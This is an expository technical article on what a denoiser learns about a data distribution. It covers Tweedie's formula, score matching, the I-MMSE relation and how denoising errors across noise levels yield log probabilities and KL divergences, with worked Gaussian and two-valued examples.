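# Denoising and the data distribution: what a denoiser learns and what its error shows

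## What is denoising, and what is a model of a data distribution?

Denoising is the recovery of clean data from a corrupted copy. Milanfar and Delbracio (2024) remark in *Denoising* that there has been noise to contend with for as long as there have been sensors. Denoising was originally used to get better pictures and clearer recordings, and machine learning also uses it to learn a probability distribution from examples. A person who restores a smudged word relies on knowing which words are common, and a program that cleans up photographs well must likewise rely on which photographs are likely. The program's denoising error is therefore a candidate measure of how much it has learned about the distribution.

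In neural networks, the idea goes back to the denoising autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into an internal code and then reconstructs the input from that code. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (2008), Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues set a fixed share of each input's components, chosen at random, to zero and trained the network to restore the missing values. They wanted good internal codes with which to initialise deep classifiers, and they reasoned that the network could restore missing values only by exploiting the dependencies between parts of the input, which are features of the distribution. (They credit earlier denoising with autoencoders to LeCun and to Gallinari and co-workers, both in 1987.) Thickstun's *Denoising Autoencoders* notes that this use has faded. The training method is now used to build generative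 models, mainly diffusion models, which generate an image or a sound by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps with a trained denoiser.

### Noise and error

Most of the theory concerns one kind of corruption. A clean data point x is a list of d numbers. For a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, d is 3,072. The corruption adds an independent random number from a bell curve to each of them:

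y = x + σz

Here z is standard Gaussian noise (mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate) and σ is the noise level. Information theorists prefer the signal-to-noise ratio γ = 1/σ², which is large when the noise is small.

A denoiser is a function f that takes y and returns an estimate of x. Its mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, over both the clean data and the noise:

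MSE(f, σ) = E‖x − f(y)‖²

Image researchers often report this error on a logarithmic scale as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher values mean less error. PSNR, in decibels, is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the squared range of pixel values to the mean squared error per pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 gives a PSNR of 20 decibels, and halving the error adds about 3 decibels.

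### Densities and models of them

A probability density p assigns a non-negative number to every possible x, and its integral over any region is the probability that a data point falls there. The space of possible images is enormous, and almost all of it is static, with photographs occupying a very small part. Nobody can write down p for photographs. Researchers have only a finite collection of examples, which they treat as independent draws from p. The density of the noisy data is the smoothed density p_σ, which is p blurred by the Gaussian noise, and the blur widens as σ grows.

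A model of the distribution can, in the most demanding sense, be a function that returns a probability or density for any x. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains why this is hard. A network can easily output a single number E(x) for each input, and exp(−E(x)) is always positive, but a density must also integrate to one. The model therefore has to be

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where the normalising constant Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over every possible image. In thousands of dimensions that integral is usually out of reach.

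The energy E is the negative log density, with or without the constant log Z. Probable data have low energy. The score is the gradient of the log density with respect to x, and it points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. It equals minus the gradient of the energy. Z drops out of the score because it does not depend on x, which makes the score much easier to learn than the density.

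To compare a model density q with the data density p, the usual quantity is the KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = E[log p(x) − log q(x)], averaged over data x drawn from p

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a model q from the data distribution p is the average extra log loss from predicting the data with q instead of p. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that does occur. It is also not symmetric. If the data are Gaussian with variance 4 and the model is Gaussian with variance 1, both with mean zero, the divergence is about 0.81 in natural-log units; with the roles exchanged, it is about 0.32. In practice, a researcher can measure only the part that involves q, because the average of log p(x) depends on the unknown p. That part is enough to rank two models on the same data, but not to determine how far either one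 is from p.

For images, the measurable part is usually reported as bits per dimension, which is the average of −log₂ P(x) divided by d. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets this as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. With 8-bit colour values, a model that achieves 3 bits per dimension would shrink a 3,072-value image from 24,576 bits to about 9,200. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous density could score arbitrarily well by placing ever taller spikes on them. The standard remedy, which *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes, is to add noise, typically uniform over one unit, to each pixel value before evaluating the density.

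A weaker sense of "model" asks only for samples. Generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real data, produce images without ever defining a density. Researchers generally judge such output by the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They pass real and generated images through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, summarise each set of resulting feature vectors by its mean μ and covariance Σ, and compute

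FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, but zero does not mean equal: as *MIND* (2026) points out, very different distributions can share a mean and a covariance. The problem is not only theoretical. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report that real validation images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, have an FID of 1.68 against the training images. Their own one-step generator reaches 0.72, "better" than real photographs, although people can still clearly tell generated images from real ones.

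A model can also produce good samples while assigning very poor probabilities. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) warns that analyses based on samples can mislead about density estimation. In an extreme case, a program that prints a randomly chosen training photograph produces flawless samples but assigns zero probability to every new photograph.

On its face, a denoiser is not a model in either of these senses. It returns no probability, and its output is an estimate of one particular clean image. Any information it contains about the distribution is implicit in how its output varies with its input. According to Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, denoisers for all noise levels together define a density of clean images through the process that turns noise into samples.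 How close that density is to the true one depends on how close the denoisers are to optimal.

### The best denoiser

Fix a single noisy input y. Many clean points could have produced it, some more plausibly than others. Bayes' rule gives their probabilities, the posterior distribution p(x|y), which is proportional to p(x) times exp(−‖y − x‖²/2σ²). A clean point has a high posterior probability if it is common in the data and lies near y. The denoiser has to return one answer, a, and its expected squared error for this input is

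E[‖x − a‖² | y] = ‖a‖² − 2a·E[x|y] + E[‖x‖² | y]

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = E[x|y], the posterior mean. This is the average of all clean data that could have produced y, weighted by their probability given y. Milanfar and Delbracio point out in their version of the proof that the total error is the average of the errors at each y, so a function that is best for each input is best overall.

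Write m(y) for the posterior mean and take any other denoiser f. Its mistake splits into two pieces, x − f(y) = (x − m(y)) + (m(y) − f(y)). Squaring and averaging produces a cross term, but for a given y the second piece is fixed and the first averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is

E‖x − f(y)‖² = E‖x − m(y)‖² + E‖m(y) − f(y)‖²

In this identity, the term E‖x − m(y)‖² is the minimum error. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation in Gaussian Noise*, describe it as the average variance of the posterior, which is the uncertainty about x that remains once y is known. It depends only on the data and the noise level, so training can reduce only the other term, E‖m(y) − f(y)‖². This is the excess error, the mean squared distance between the denoiser and the posterior mean.

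A network can learn to approximate m(y) without ever being given m(y) as a target. Each training example pairs a noisy input with the one clean point that produced it. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains this as ordinary least-squares regression, in which the function with the lowest squared error returns the average of the different targets paired with similar inputs. At high noise, the posterior mean of a photograph is a blend of many plausible photographs and looks blurry, so the denoiser with the lowest error does not produce the most realistic output.

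### An example in one dimension

Suppose the data are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1. For Gaussian data the posterior mean is a fixed multiple of the input, so it is enough to compare denoisers of the form f(y) = ay. The error of such a denoiser is

4(1 − a)² + a²

where 4(1 − a)² is the signal lost by shrinking and a² is the noise let through. The minimum is at a = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the error there is 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8. Returning the input unchanged (a = 1) loses no signal but keeps all the noise, for an error of 1. The excess error is 0.2, and the identity above gives the same figure: the two denoisers differ by 0.2y, the variance of y is 5, and 0.04 × 5 = 0.2.

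The multiplier a depends on the variance of the data. It would be 0.5 for variance 1 and 0.9 for variance 9. If we know that the data are Gaussian with mean zero and that the noise has variance 1, we can compute the data variance from the best denoiser's multiplier as a/(1 − a), which is 4 for a = 0.8.

However, the best denoiser depends on more than the variance of the data. Data that are +1 or −1 with equal probability have variance 1, the same as a standard Gaussian, but with noise of variance 1 their posterior mean is the S-shaped curve tanh(y) instead of the straight line 0.5y. The minimum error is about 0.45, by Guo and colleagues' formula for two-valued data, compared with 0.5 for the Gaussian. At y = 0 the best denoiser returns 0, a value that never occurs in the data, which is the one-dimensional counterpart of the blurry photograph.

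### Two separate questions

These examples raise the question of how much of the data distribution the ideal denoiser, the posterior mean, determines. This question is purely mathematical and involves no network or training set. The answer starts from a formula that links the posterior mean to the score of the smoothed density.

The average test error of a trained denoiser f does not show on its own how close f is to the best possible denoiser. Suppose the error is 0.8, with noise of variance 1. On Gaussian data of variance 4, that is the best possible result. On Gaussian data of variance 0.8, a "denoiser" that ignores its input and always returns zero has the same error, while the best possible is about 0.44. Distinguishing the two cases requires the minimum error, which nobody knows for photographs. Even if we knew how far the error of f exceeded the minimum, that would give only the typical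 distance between f and the posterior mean. It would not show on which inputs they differ, or whether the difference matters for the distribution that f would generate.

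## Why does the best denoiser contain the gradient of the log density?

The posterior mean m(y) is an average over clean data points, while the score is the slope of a log density, and nothing in the two definitions suggests a connection. For Gaussian noise, one equation links them:

m(y) = y + σ² ∇log p_σ(y)

The best denoiser moves a noisy input y in the direction in which the log density of the noisy data rises fastest, by σ² times the steepness of the rise. We can therefore compute the gradient of that log density, called the score, from the denoiser's output m(y) as (m(y) − y)/σ².

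### The proof

The noisy density at y adds up contributions from every clean point that could have produced y:

p_σ(y) = ∫ g(y − x) p(x) dx

Here g is the density of the noise, and g(y − x) is proportional to exp(−‖y − x‖²/2σ²). Only g depends on y, and its gradient with respect to y is g times (x − y)/σ². Hence

∇p_σ(y) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − y) g(y − x) p(x) dx

Dividing both sides by p_σ(y) turns the left side into ∇log p_σ(y). On the right, g(y − x)p(x)/p_σ(y) is the posterior p(x|y) by Bayes' rule, so the integral becomes the posterior average of x − y, which is m(y) − y. Multiplying by σ² and rearranging gives the formula. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli give the proof in this form in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*.

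We can check this formula on the earlier examples. If the data are Gaussian with variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, the noisy data are Gaussian with variance 5. Their score is −y/5, and adding y gives 0.8y, the denoiser we found earlier by minimising the error directly. If the data are +1 or −1 with equal probability, the noisy density is the average of two bell curves. Its logarithm is −y²/2 + log cosh(y) plus a constant, so the score is −y + tanh(y). Adding y gives tanh(y), which also matches the earlier result.

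The formula comes from statistics. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), Robbins studied a repeated estimation problem in which the true values come from a fixed but unknown distribution. Robbins first showed, for counts, that the best estimate depends on the unknown distribution only through the distribution of the observations. A later example in the paper, which Robbins credits to M. C. K. Tweedie, includes Gaussian noise of variance 1 as a special case. Miyasawa treated the Gaussian case in 1961, according to Raphan and Simoncelli's *Least squares estimation without priors or supervision* (2010). Machine-learning papers usually name the result after Tweedie.

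### What the formula needs

Computing a posterior mean normally requires the prior, which here is the density p of the clean data. But the formula depends on p only through the density of the noisy data, which we can estimate from noisy data alone. Suppose an astronomer has a million brightness readings, each with Gaussian error of known size. The astronomer could estimate the density of the readings, differentiate its logarithm, and use the formula to get a nearly optimal denoiser without knowing any of the true brightnesses.

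The formula holds at every noise level σ and for almost any clean data, even data without a density, as in the two-valued example. The denoiser can also reach the clean value in one step, without climbing the density in many small ones. Raphan and Simoncelli illustrate this with data that take only three values. Near an isolated value a, the noisy density is close to a single bell curve centred on a, whose score is (a − y)/σ². Adding σ² times this score to y gives exactly a, the clean value.

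The conditions that do matter concern the noise, the error measure and the denoiser:

- The noise must be Gaussian, independent of the data and of known size. The proof used the fact that differentiating g brings down a factor of x − y, and other corruptions need other formulas.
- The error must be squared error. The denoiser with the least absolute error returns the posterior median, which for the two-valued data is just the sign of y. Subtracting y from that and dividing by σ² does not give the score.
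- The denoiser must be the population optimum, meaning the one with the least error over the whole distribution of clean data. If it is instead the optimum for a finite training set, the formula gives the score of the training set blurred by the noise.
- The score belongs to the smoothed density p_σ and not to p. In the Gaussian example the clean score is −x/4, and using it in place of −y/5 would give 0.75y, which is not the best denoiser.

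### What the denoiser's derivatives show

Differentiating once more gives information about the spread of the posterior as well as its mean. The Jacobian J(y) of the best denoiser is the d × d matrix of its partial derivatives: entry (i, j) is the rate at which output coordinate i changes with input coordinate j. To find it, first ask how the posterior probability of a clean point x changes as y moves. By Bayes' rule, log p(x|y) is log p(x) + log g(y − x) − log p_σ(y), and its gradient with respect to y is

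(x − y)/σ² − (m(y) − y)/σ² = (x − m(y))/σ²

The second term on the left is the score, rewritten with the formula. Since m(y) is the integral of x p(x|y), its derivative is the posterior average of x(x − m(y))ᵀ/σ². The deviation x − m(y) averages to zero, so replacing the leading x with x − m(y) changes nothing, and the result is a covariance:

J(y) = Cov[x|y] / σ²

Differentiating the first formula gives a second expression for the same matrix, J(y) = I + σ² ∇² log p_σ(y), where I is the identity matrix and ∇² denotes the matrix of second derivatives. Kadkhodaie and colleagues derive both expressions.

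So although the denoiser returns only one estimate, its sensitivity to the input gives the uncertainty of that estimate. In the Gaussian example the slope is 0.8 and σ² is 1, so the posterior variance is 0.8, which matches the minimum error found earlier. For the two-valued data the slope of tanh(y) is 1 − tanh²(y). At y = 0 this is 1, the full variance of the data, because +1 and −1 are equally likely. At y = 3 it is about 0.01, because the clean value is almost certainly +1. Summing the posterior variances over the coordinates and averaging over y gives

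minimum error = σ² E[tr J(y)]

A covariance matrix is symmetric and positive semidefinite, so J(y) has perpendicular eigenvectors and no negative eigenvalues. A small change in the input along an eigenvector changes the output in the same direction by that amount times the eigenvalue. If the data are Gaussian with variance v along some eigenvector, the eigenvalue is v/(v + σ²). With σ = 1, the eigenvalue is about 0.99 in a direction where the data have variance 100, so the denoiser keeps nearly all the variation in that direction. If the variance is only 0.01, the eigenvalue is about 0.01 and the denoiser removes nearly all the variation.

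The Jacobian therefore describes the local shape of the data. Photographs, for example, lie roughly on a thin curved surface in the space of all images, since shifting or brightening a photograph slightly gives another plausible photograph, whereas changing its pixels at random does not. For data on such a surface, the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near 1 at low noise point along the surface, and their number is its local dimension. Kadkhodaie and colleagues consider a simple case where the data are one face image at every possible brightness. The Jacobian of the best denoiser then has one eigenvalue of 1, in the direction of the image itself, and all its other eigenvalues are 0. The denoiser's error is σ², however many pixels the image has.

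Eigenvalues of J can also exceed 1. With σ = 0.5, the best denoiser for the two-valued data is tanh(4y), which has slope 4 at zero. An input halfway between two clusters is ambiguous, and a small push moves the output most of the way towards one of them. We can see from the second expression for J that an eigenvalue exceeds 1 wherever the log density of the noisy data curves upwards.

All of this holds for the ideal denoiser, but may not hold for a trained one. Kadkhodaie and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of networks trained on photographs and found oscillating patterns that follow the contours of the image. They then trained a network on the single face at varying brightness, where the best denoiser has only one non-zero eigenvalue. The trained network had similar oscillating patterns with eigenvalues above zero, and its error was correspondingly higher than the best denoiser's. The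 eigenvectors of a trained network therefore reflect its architecture and training as well as its data.

### Score matching

Machine learning researchers arrived at the score through a different problem, which did not involve noise. They wanted to fit a density of the form exp(−E(x))/Z when they could not compute Z. The standard method, maximum likelihood, adjusts E until the data have high probability. It cannot ignore Z, because then lowering E everywhere would appear to make the data more probable. Researchers had relied on slow random simulations or on approximations to Z that could be poor.

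Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, proposed comparing scores instead of densities. Let s(x) be the model's score, −∇E(x), which does not involve Z. The proposal is to minimise

½ E‖s(x) − ∇log p(x)‖²

over data x drawn from p. The obvious objection is that ∇log p is unknown, and estimating it looks at least as hard as the original problem. But expanding the square gives ½E‖s(x)‖², a term that does not depend on the model, and the cross term −E[s(x)·∇log p(x)]. Since p∇log p = ∇p, the cross term equals −∫ s(x)·∇p(x) dx, and integration by parts moves the derivative from p to s. The objective becomes

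E[½‖s(x)‖² + tr ∇s(x)] + constant

where tr ∇s(x) is the sum of the derivatives of each coordinate of s with respect to the same coordinate of x. The unknown score has disappeared, and an average over the data is enough to estimate what remains. Hyvärinen's proof requires that p be differentiable, that both scores have finite mean square, and that p(x)s(x) go to zero far from the origin.

Suppose the data has mean 0 and variance 4, and the model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v. The model's score is then −x/v, and the score matching objective is 2/v² − 1/v, which is smallest at v = 4. Without the derivative term, −1/v, the best model would be infinitely wide and flat. The derivative term counteracts this by lowering the objective for models that peak sharply at the data. Hyvärinen shows that for Gaussian models in any dimension, score matching gives exactly the maximum-likelihood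 estimate on every sample.

More generally, if the model family contains the true distribution and each parameter value gives a different density that is positive everywhere, only the true parameter value minimises the objective. The estimate then converges to that value as data accumulate, provided the optimiser finds the global minimum. In Hyvärinen's simulations with four-dimensional data and samples of 500 to 16,000 points, the errors shrank towards zero as the sample grew and were slightly larger than those of maximum likelihood.

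Adding noise solves two problems with using this on images. The derivative term takes a lot of computation when s is a large network and d is in the thousands. The theorem also assumes a differentiable density, which data on a thin surface do not have.

### Why training a denoiser is score matching

Vincent, the first author of the 2008 paper on denoising autoencoders, made the connection in 2011. Suppose we want a function s that matches the score of the smoothed density, so that we would like to minimise

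A(s) = E‖s(y) − ∇log p_σ(y)‖²

We cannot compute this, because p_σ is unknown. But during training we know the clean point x behind each y, so we can compute

B(s) = E‖s(y) − (x − y)/σ²‖²

The target (x − y)/σ² is the gradient of the log density of the noise around one particular x. For a single example, it can be far from the score at y, which is the gradient of the log density of all the noisy data. But Vincent proved that the mean squared error between s(y) and the target differs from the mean squared error between s(y) and the score only by a constant that does not depend on s.

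To see why, expand both squares. Each contains E‖s(y)‖². The cross term in B is −2E[s(y)·(x − y)/σ²]. Average it first over all the clean points that could have produced a given y. Since s(y) is fixed once y is, only (x − y)/σ² changes, to its average (m(y) − y)/σ², which is ∇log p_σ(y) by the formula proved above. So the cross terms are equal too. The remaining terms do not involve s, and

B(s) − A(s) = d/σ² − E‖∇log p_σ(y)‖²

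If the denoiser is f(y) = y + σ² s(y), then s(y) − (x − y)/σ² equals (f(y) − x)/σ², so B is the mean squared error of f divided by σ⁴. A is the amount by which that error exceeds its minimum, also divided by σ⁴. B and A therefore differ by a constant, the minimum error divided by σ⁴, which is 1 − 5/25 = 0.8 in the Gaussian example.

The constant doesn't affect training, because A and B are minimized by the same parameters and have the same gradient with respect to them. A network trained on ordinary pairs of noisy and clean images is therefore learning the score of the smoothed density, a method called denoising score matching. The constant does matter when measuring A, since recovering A from the observed B again requires the unknown minimum error.

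The excess error is σ⁴ times the squared score error, so at σ = 0.1 an excess error of 0.001 corresponds to a squared score error of 10. De Bortoli, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) stress this amplification in *Target Score Matching*. It makes score estimates poor at low noise even when the denoised images look almost perfect.

Vincent's theorem covered only denoisers in which s is the gradient of an explicit model log density. Block, Mroueh and Rakhlin (2020), in *Generative Modeling with Denoising Auto-Encoders and Langevin Sampling*, proved the equivalence for arbitrary functions. As a corollary, they recovered the exact formula for the best denoiser at any noise level, since the s that minimises A is the score.

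A parallel line of work in statistics and vision had reached much the same place. Raphan and Simoncelli wanted to train denoisers without clean data, and they built on a 1981 result by Charles Stein that expresses the mean squared error of any sufficiently smooth denoiser through noisy data alone:

MSE(f, σ) = E[‖y − f(y)‖² + 2σ² tr ∇f(y)] − σ²d

For f(y) = 0.8y in the Gaussian example, this is 0.2 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.8, without any reference to x. Substituting f(y) = y + σ² s(y) gives

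MSE(f, σ) = 2σ⁴ E[½‖s(y)‖² + tr ∇s(y)] + σ²d

The expectation is Hyvärinen's objective, applied to noisy instead of clean data. Raphan and Simoncelli therefore interpret score matching as a search for the density whose denoiser has the least error. They published a preliminary version of this work, *Learning to be Bayesian without Supervision* (2007), before Vincent's paper.

### Small noise and contractive autoencoders

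Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, asked what a denoising autoencoder learns about the clean density if nothing restricts the function it can represent. Their answer concerns the limit of small noise. Writing r for the best reconstruction function, they proved that

r(x) = x + σ² ∇log p(x) + o(σ²)

where o(σ²) stands for an error that shrinks faster than σ². Here the score is that of the clean density, and the price is that the formula is only approximate. For the Gaussian data of variance 4, it gives a multiplier of 0.75 at σ = 1, where the exact value is 0.8. At σ = 0.1 it gives 0.9975, and the exact multiplier is 0.997506.

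Alain and Bengio also explained why a different kind of autoencoder had seemed to learn similar things. A contractive autoencoder receives no noise. Its training instead penalises large derivatives, which discourages it from responding to changes in the input. For a small noise vector e, r(x + e) is approximately r(x) plus the Jacobian of r times e. Averaging the squared error over e, they found that the denoising loss is

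E[‖r(x) − x‖² + σ² ‖∂r/∂x‖²] + o(σ²)

where ‖∂r/∂x‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. (The derivation assumes that r approaches the identity as the noise vanishes.) Small noise thus acts as a contractive penalty on the whole reconstruction function, with σ² as its weight.

Minimising the penalised loss gives the same approximate score, provided that p is positive and continuously differentiable everywhere. The first term of the loss is smallest when r reproduces the data, and the second is smallest when r is constant. Minimising their sum therefore preserves differences between likely inputs and suppresses other differences. In a one-dimensional numerical test, Alain and Bengio reduced σ from 1.00 to 0.06, and the score estimates from both methods converged to the true score.

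Alain and Bengio also trained a small denoising autoencoder on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, with σ = 0.01. The residual r(x) − x pointed towards the nearest part of the spiral. It was close to zero on the spiral and also halfway between two arms, where there were no data. Earlier researchers had treated reconstruction error as an energy, with a small error meaning a probable input. Alain and Bengio concluded that the error instead measures the size of the energy's gradient, which is zero at local minima of the density as well as at local maxima.

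The two-valued data with σ = 0.5 show the same thing in numbers. The residual tanh(4y) − y is 0 at y = 0 and about −0.0007 at y = 1, so the best denoiser leaves both inputs almost unchanged. Yet the noisy density is about 3.7 times as high at 1 as at 0. To recover that ratio, one has to add up the residuals along a path between the two points:

log p_σ(b) − log p_σ(a) = ∫ (m(y) − y)/σ² · dy, integrated from a to b

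From 0 to 1 the integral is about 1.31, and exp(1.31) is about 3.7. Such integrals give the ratio of the densities at any two points, and a density must integrate to one, so the best denoiser at a single noise level determines the whole smoothed density.

Bigdeli, Lin and colleagues avoid the integration in *Learning Generative Models using Denoising Density Estimators* (2020) by training a network with a single output, whose gradient they fit to the noise. At the optimum, the output is log p_σ plus an unknown constant. They add that Gaussian blur is invertible, so in principle p_σ determines the clean density too. The residual of an ordinary trained denoiser need not be the gradient of any function, so its integral between two points can depend on the path.

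## How do denoising errors at all noise levels add up to a probability?

The score formula recovers ratios of densities from a denoiser's outputs. The minimum denoising errors at all noise levels form a curve, and the area under that curve is closely related to a log probability. The error at a single noise level is not enough, because very different distributions can have the same error there.

The result comes from information theory, and it starts with mutual information. For clean data x and noisy data y, this is the average of log p(y|x) − log p(y). It equals the average reduction in log loss when someone who has to predict x also gets to see y. Mutual information is zero when the noise swamps the data, and it rises as the noise falls. Write I(γ) for the mutual information at signal-to-noise ratio γ, and mmse(γ) for the minimum error there. In *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square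 Error in Gaussian Channels* (2005), Guo, Shamai and Verdú proved that

dI/dγ = ½ mmse(γ)

The logarithms are natural, so information is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The theorem, known as the I-MMSE relation, holds for any data with finite variance, even if they have no density. According to Guo and colleagues, earlier researchers had noticed only the special case where γ approaches zero.

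For Gaussian data of variance 4, the mutual information is ½ log(1 + 4γ) and its derivative is 2/(1 + 4γ). At γ = 1 the derivative is 0.4, half the minimum error of 0.8 found earlier.

### Why information grows at half the error

The proof compares two noisy copies of the same data x. The first, y₁, has signal-to-noise ratio γ + δ, where δ is very small. The second, y₂, is y₁ with a little more noise added, so that its ratio is γ. All the information y₂ contains about x is already in y₁, so the difference I(γ + δ) − I(γ) is the information about x that y₁ adds once y₂ is known.

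Given y₂, x still has a spread of possible values, described by the posterior p(x|y₂). Because the noise is Gaussian, also seeing y₁ is equivalent to making a fresh observation of x at the tiny signal-to-noise ratio δ. An observation this faint carries information equal to δ/2 times the variance of the quantity observed. Here that is the posterior variance, whose average over y₂ is mmse(γ), so the information grows by δ/2 times mmse(γ).

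In this limit, the information depends on the posterior's variance v but not on its shape. A faint signal under heavy Gaussian noise produces an almost exactly Gaussian output, so it carries about as much information as a Gaussian signal of the same variance. That amount is ½ log(1 + δv) nats, or about δv/2.

### The probability of a single data point

The theorem is about averages over all the data. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, gave a version for one data point at a time. Fix a clean x, add noise to it many times, and let mmse(x, γ) be the average squared error of the best denoiser on these noisy copies. Then

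d/dγ KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)) = ½ mmse(x, γ)

where p(y|x) is the bell curve around this x and p(y) is the density of all the noisy data. Averaging over x gives back the theorem of 2005.

To turn this into a density, Kong and colleagues compare the data with a reference whose density g is known, the standard Gaussian. Let g(y) be the density of the reference after the same noise, and consider

D(x, γ) = KL(p(y|x) ‖ g(y)) − KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))

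The terms in log p(y|x) cancel, so D is the average of log p(y) − log g(y) over noisy copies of x. At γ = 0 the noise has wiped out all difference between data and reference, and D is zero. As γ grows without limit, the noisy copies close in on x, and D tends to log p(x) − log g(x). The pointwise relation gives the derivative of each term in between. Integrating that derivative from zero to infinity gives

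log p(x) = log g(x) + ½ ∫ [mmse_g(x, γ) − mmse(x, γ)] dγ

Here mmse_g(x, γ) is the error that the best denoiser for data from g makes on noisy copies of the same x. So x is more probable under p than under the Gaussian reference if the Gaussian denoiser's error minus the error of the best denoiser for p, integrated over all γ, is positive.

The Gaussian terms have simple expressions, and substituting them gives

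−log p(x) = (d/2) log(2πe) − ½ ∫ [d/(1 + γ) − mmse(x, γ)] dγ

Everything on the right is known except the error curve for x.

### Why only the gap converges

The first part of that integral does not depend on x, but it can't be absorbed into the constant because it is infinite. The second part is usually infinite too. When the noise is small, a smooth density is nearly flat on the scale of the noise, so the best denoiser can hardly improve on returning its input, which has an error of σ² = 1/γ per coordinate. The total error over d coordinates is then about d/γ, and the area under that curve grows without limit, like log γ. The errors for the data and the reference share this tail, and their difference falls off fast enough to have a finite area.

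For Gaussian data of variance 4, for example, the gap is 1/(1 + γ) − 4/(1 + 4γ), and its total area is −ln 4, or −1.39. The formula gives an average −log p(x) of 1.42 + 0.69 = 2.11 nats, which is the correct entropy for this distribution.

If the data lie on a thin surface, the area of the gap is infinite, because data that fill no volume have no finite density. In the earlier example of one face at every possible brightness, the best denoiser's error was σ² for the whole image, not σ² per pixel, so the gap shrinks as (d − 1)/γ, too slowly for its area to be finite.

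The gap also shows which noise levels matter. Gaussian data are the hardest to denoise among all data with a given covariance, so the average gap is never negative if the reference has the same mean and covariance as the data. For one-dimensional data, Guo and colleagues had already shown that half the area under the average gap is the KL divergence from the data to that Gaussian. The gap is small at high noise, where any noisy data look nearly Gaussian, and at low noise, where a linear denoiser is nearly optimal. Kong and colleagues therefore take most of their measurements at intermediate noise levels. They replace the network with the Gaussian denoiser wherever the network's measured error is higher.

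### Discrete data

Discrete data need no reference. Once the noise is much smaller than the spacing between values, rounding y to the nearest value recovers x almost every time. The error then falls exponentially as γ grows, and the area under the curve is finite by itself. In the same limit, the noisy density near x is just P(x) times the bell curve around x, so KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)) tends to −log P(x). The result is

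−log P(x) = ½ ∫ mmse(x, γ) dγ

Suppose x is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The area under the error curve is 2 ln(1/0.9) = 0.21 for +1 and 2 ln 10 = 4.6 for −1. The area is larger for −1 because in heavy noise the best denoiser's output is usually close to +1, whichever value x has.

Averaging the formula over x shows that the entropy is half the area under mmse(γ), a result also in the 2005 paper. The area does not depend on which numbers represent the values. Relabelling ±1 as ±10 makes the error a hundred times as large at γ = 0, but the error also approaches zero at values of γ a hundred times smaller.

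These formulas use the error averaged over many draws of the noise, and a single draw can be far off. Venkat and Weissman (2011), in *Pointwise Relations between Information and Estimation in Gaussian Noise*, calculated how far. They let one noisy observation of a number improve continuously as γ rises and add up half the squared error. On average, this sum equals the mutual information I(γ). In a single run, it differs from the log ratio log p(y|x) − log p(y), and the variance of that difference is exactly 2I(γ). For data that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, I(γ) tends to ln 2 as γ grows, so the sum for a complete run has mean 0.69 nats and standard deviation 1.18.

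### A denoiser for the wrong distribution

A trained network is not the best denoiser for the data. It might still be the best denoiser for some other distribution q, the one the network has in effect learned. Verdú (2009), in *Mismatched estimation and relative entropy*, found what the mistake costs (the journal version followed in 2010). Write mse_q(γ) for the error on the real data of the posterior mean computed as if they came from q. Then

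KL(p ‖ q) = ½ ∫ [mse_q(γ) − mmse(γ)] dγ

The KL divergence from the data to the model is half the excess error, integrated over all signal-to-noise ratios.

A short proof starts from the pointwise relation, which holds for any distribution of clean data. For q, it means that the derivative of KL(p(y|x) ‖ q(y)) with respect to γ is half the error that q's posterior mean makes on noisy copies of x. Averaging this over x from the real data and subtracting the same statement for p shows that the derivative of KL(p_γ ‖ q_γ), the divergence between the two noisy densities, is half the excess error. At γ = 0 the noisy densities are the same, and as γ grows the noise disappears from both.

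If the integral stops at a finite γ, it gives the divergence between the two distributions after both are blurred by the noise at that level. Venkat and Weissman also state this form.

Suppose the data are Gaussian with variance 1 and the model is Gaussian with variance 4. The model's denoiser multiplies its input by 4γ/(1 + 4γ), and its error on the real data is (1 + 16γ)/(1 + 4γ)². The minimum error is 1/(1 + γ). Some values are:

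| γ | Model's error | Minimum error | Excess error | Half the excess area so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.327 | 0.909 | 0.417 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.158 |
| 10 | 0.0958 | 0.0909 | 0.0049 | 0.292 |
| 100 | 0.00996 | 0.00990 | 0.00006 | 0.315 |

The whole area is ln 4 − 3/4 = 0.636, and half of it is 0.318 nats. Computing the KL divergence directly from the two densities gives the same value, ln 2 + 1/8 − 1/2 = 0.318. The entry 0.158 for γ = 1 is likewise the divergence between the data and the model after adding noise of variance 1, which makes them Gaussians of variance 2 and 5, respectively.

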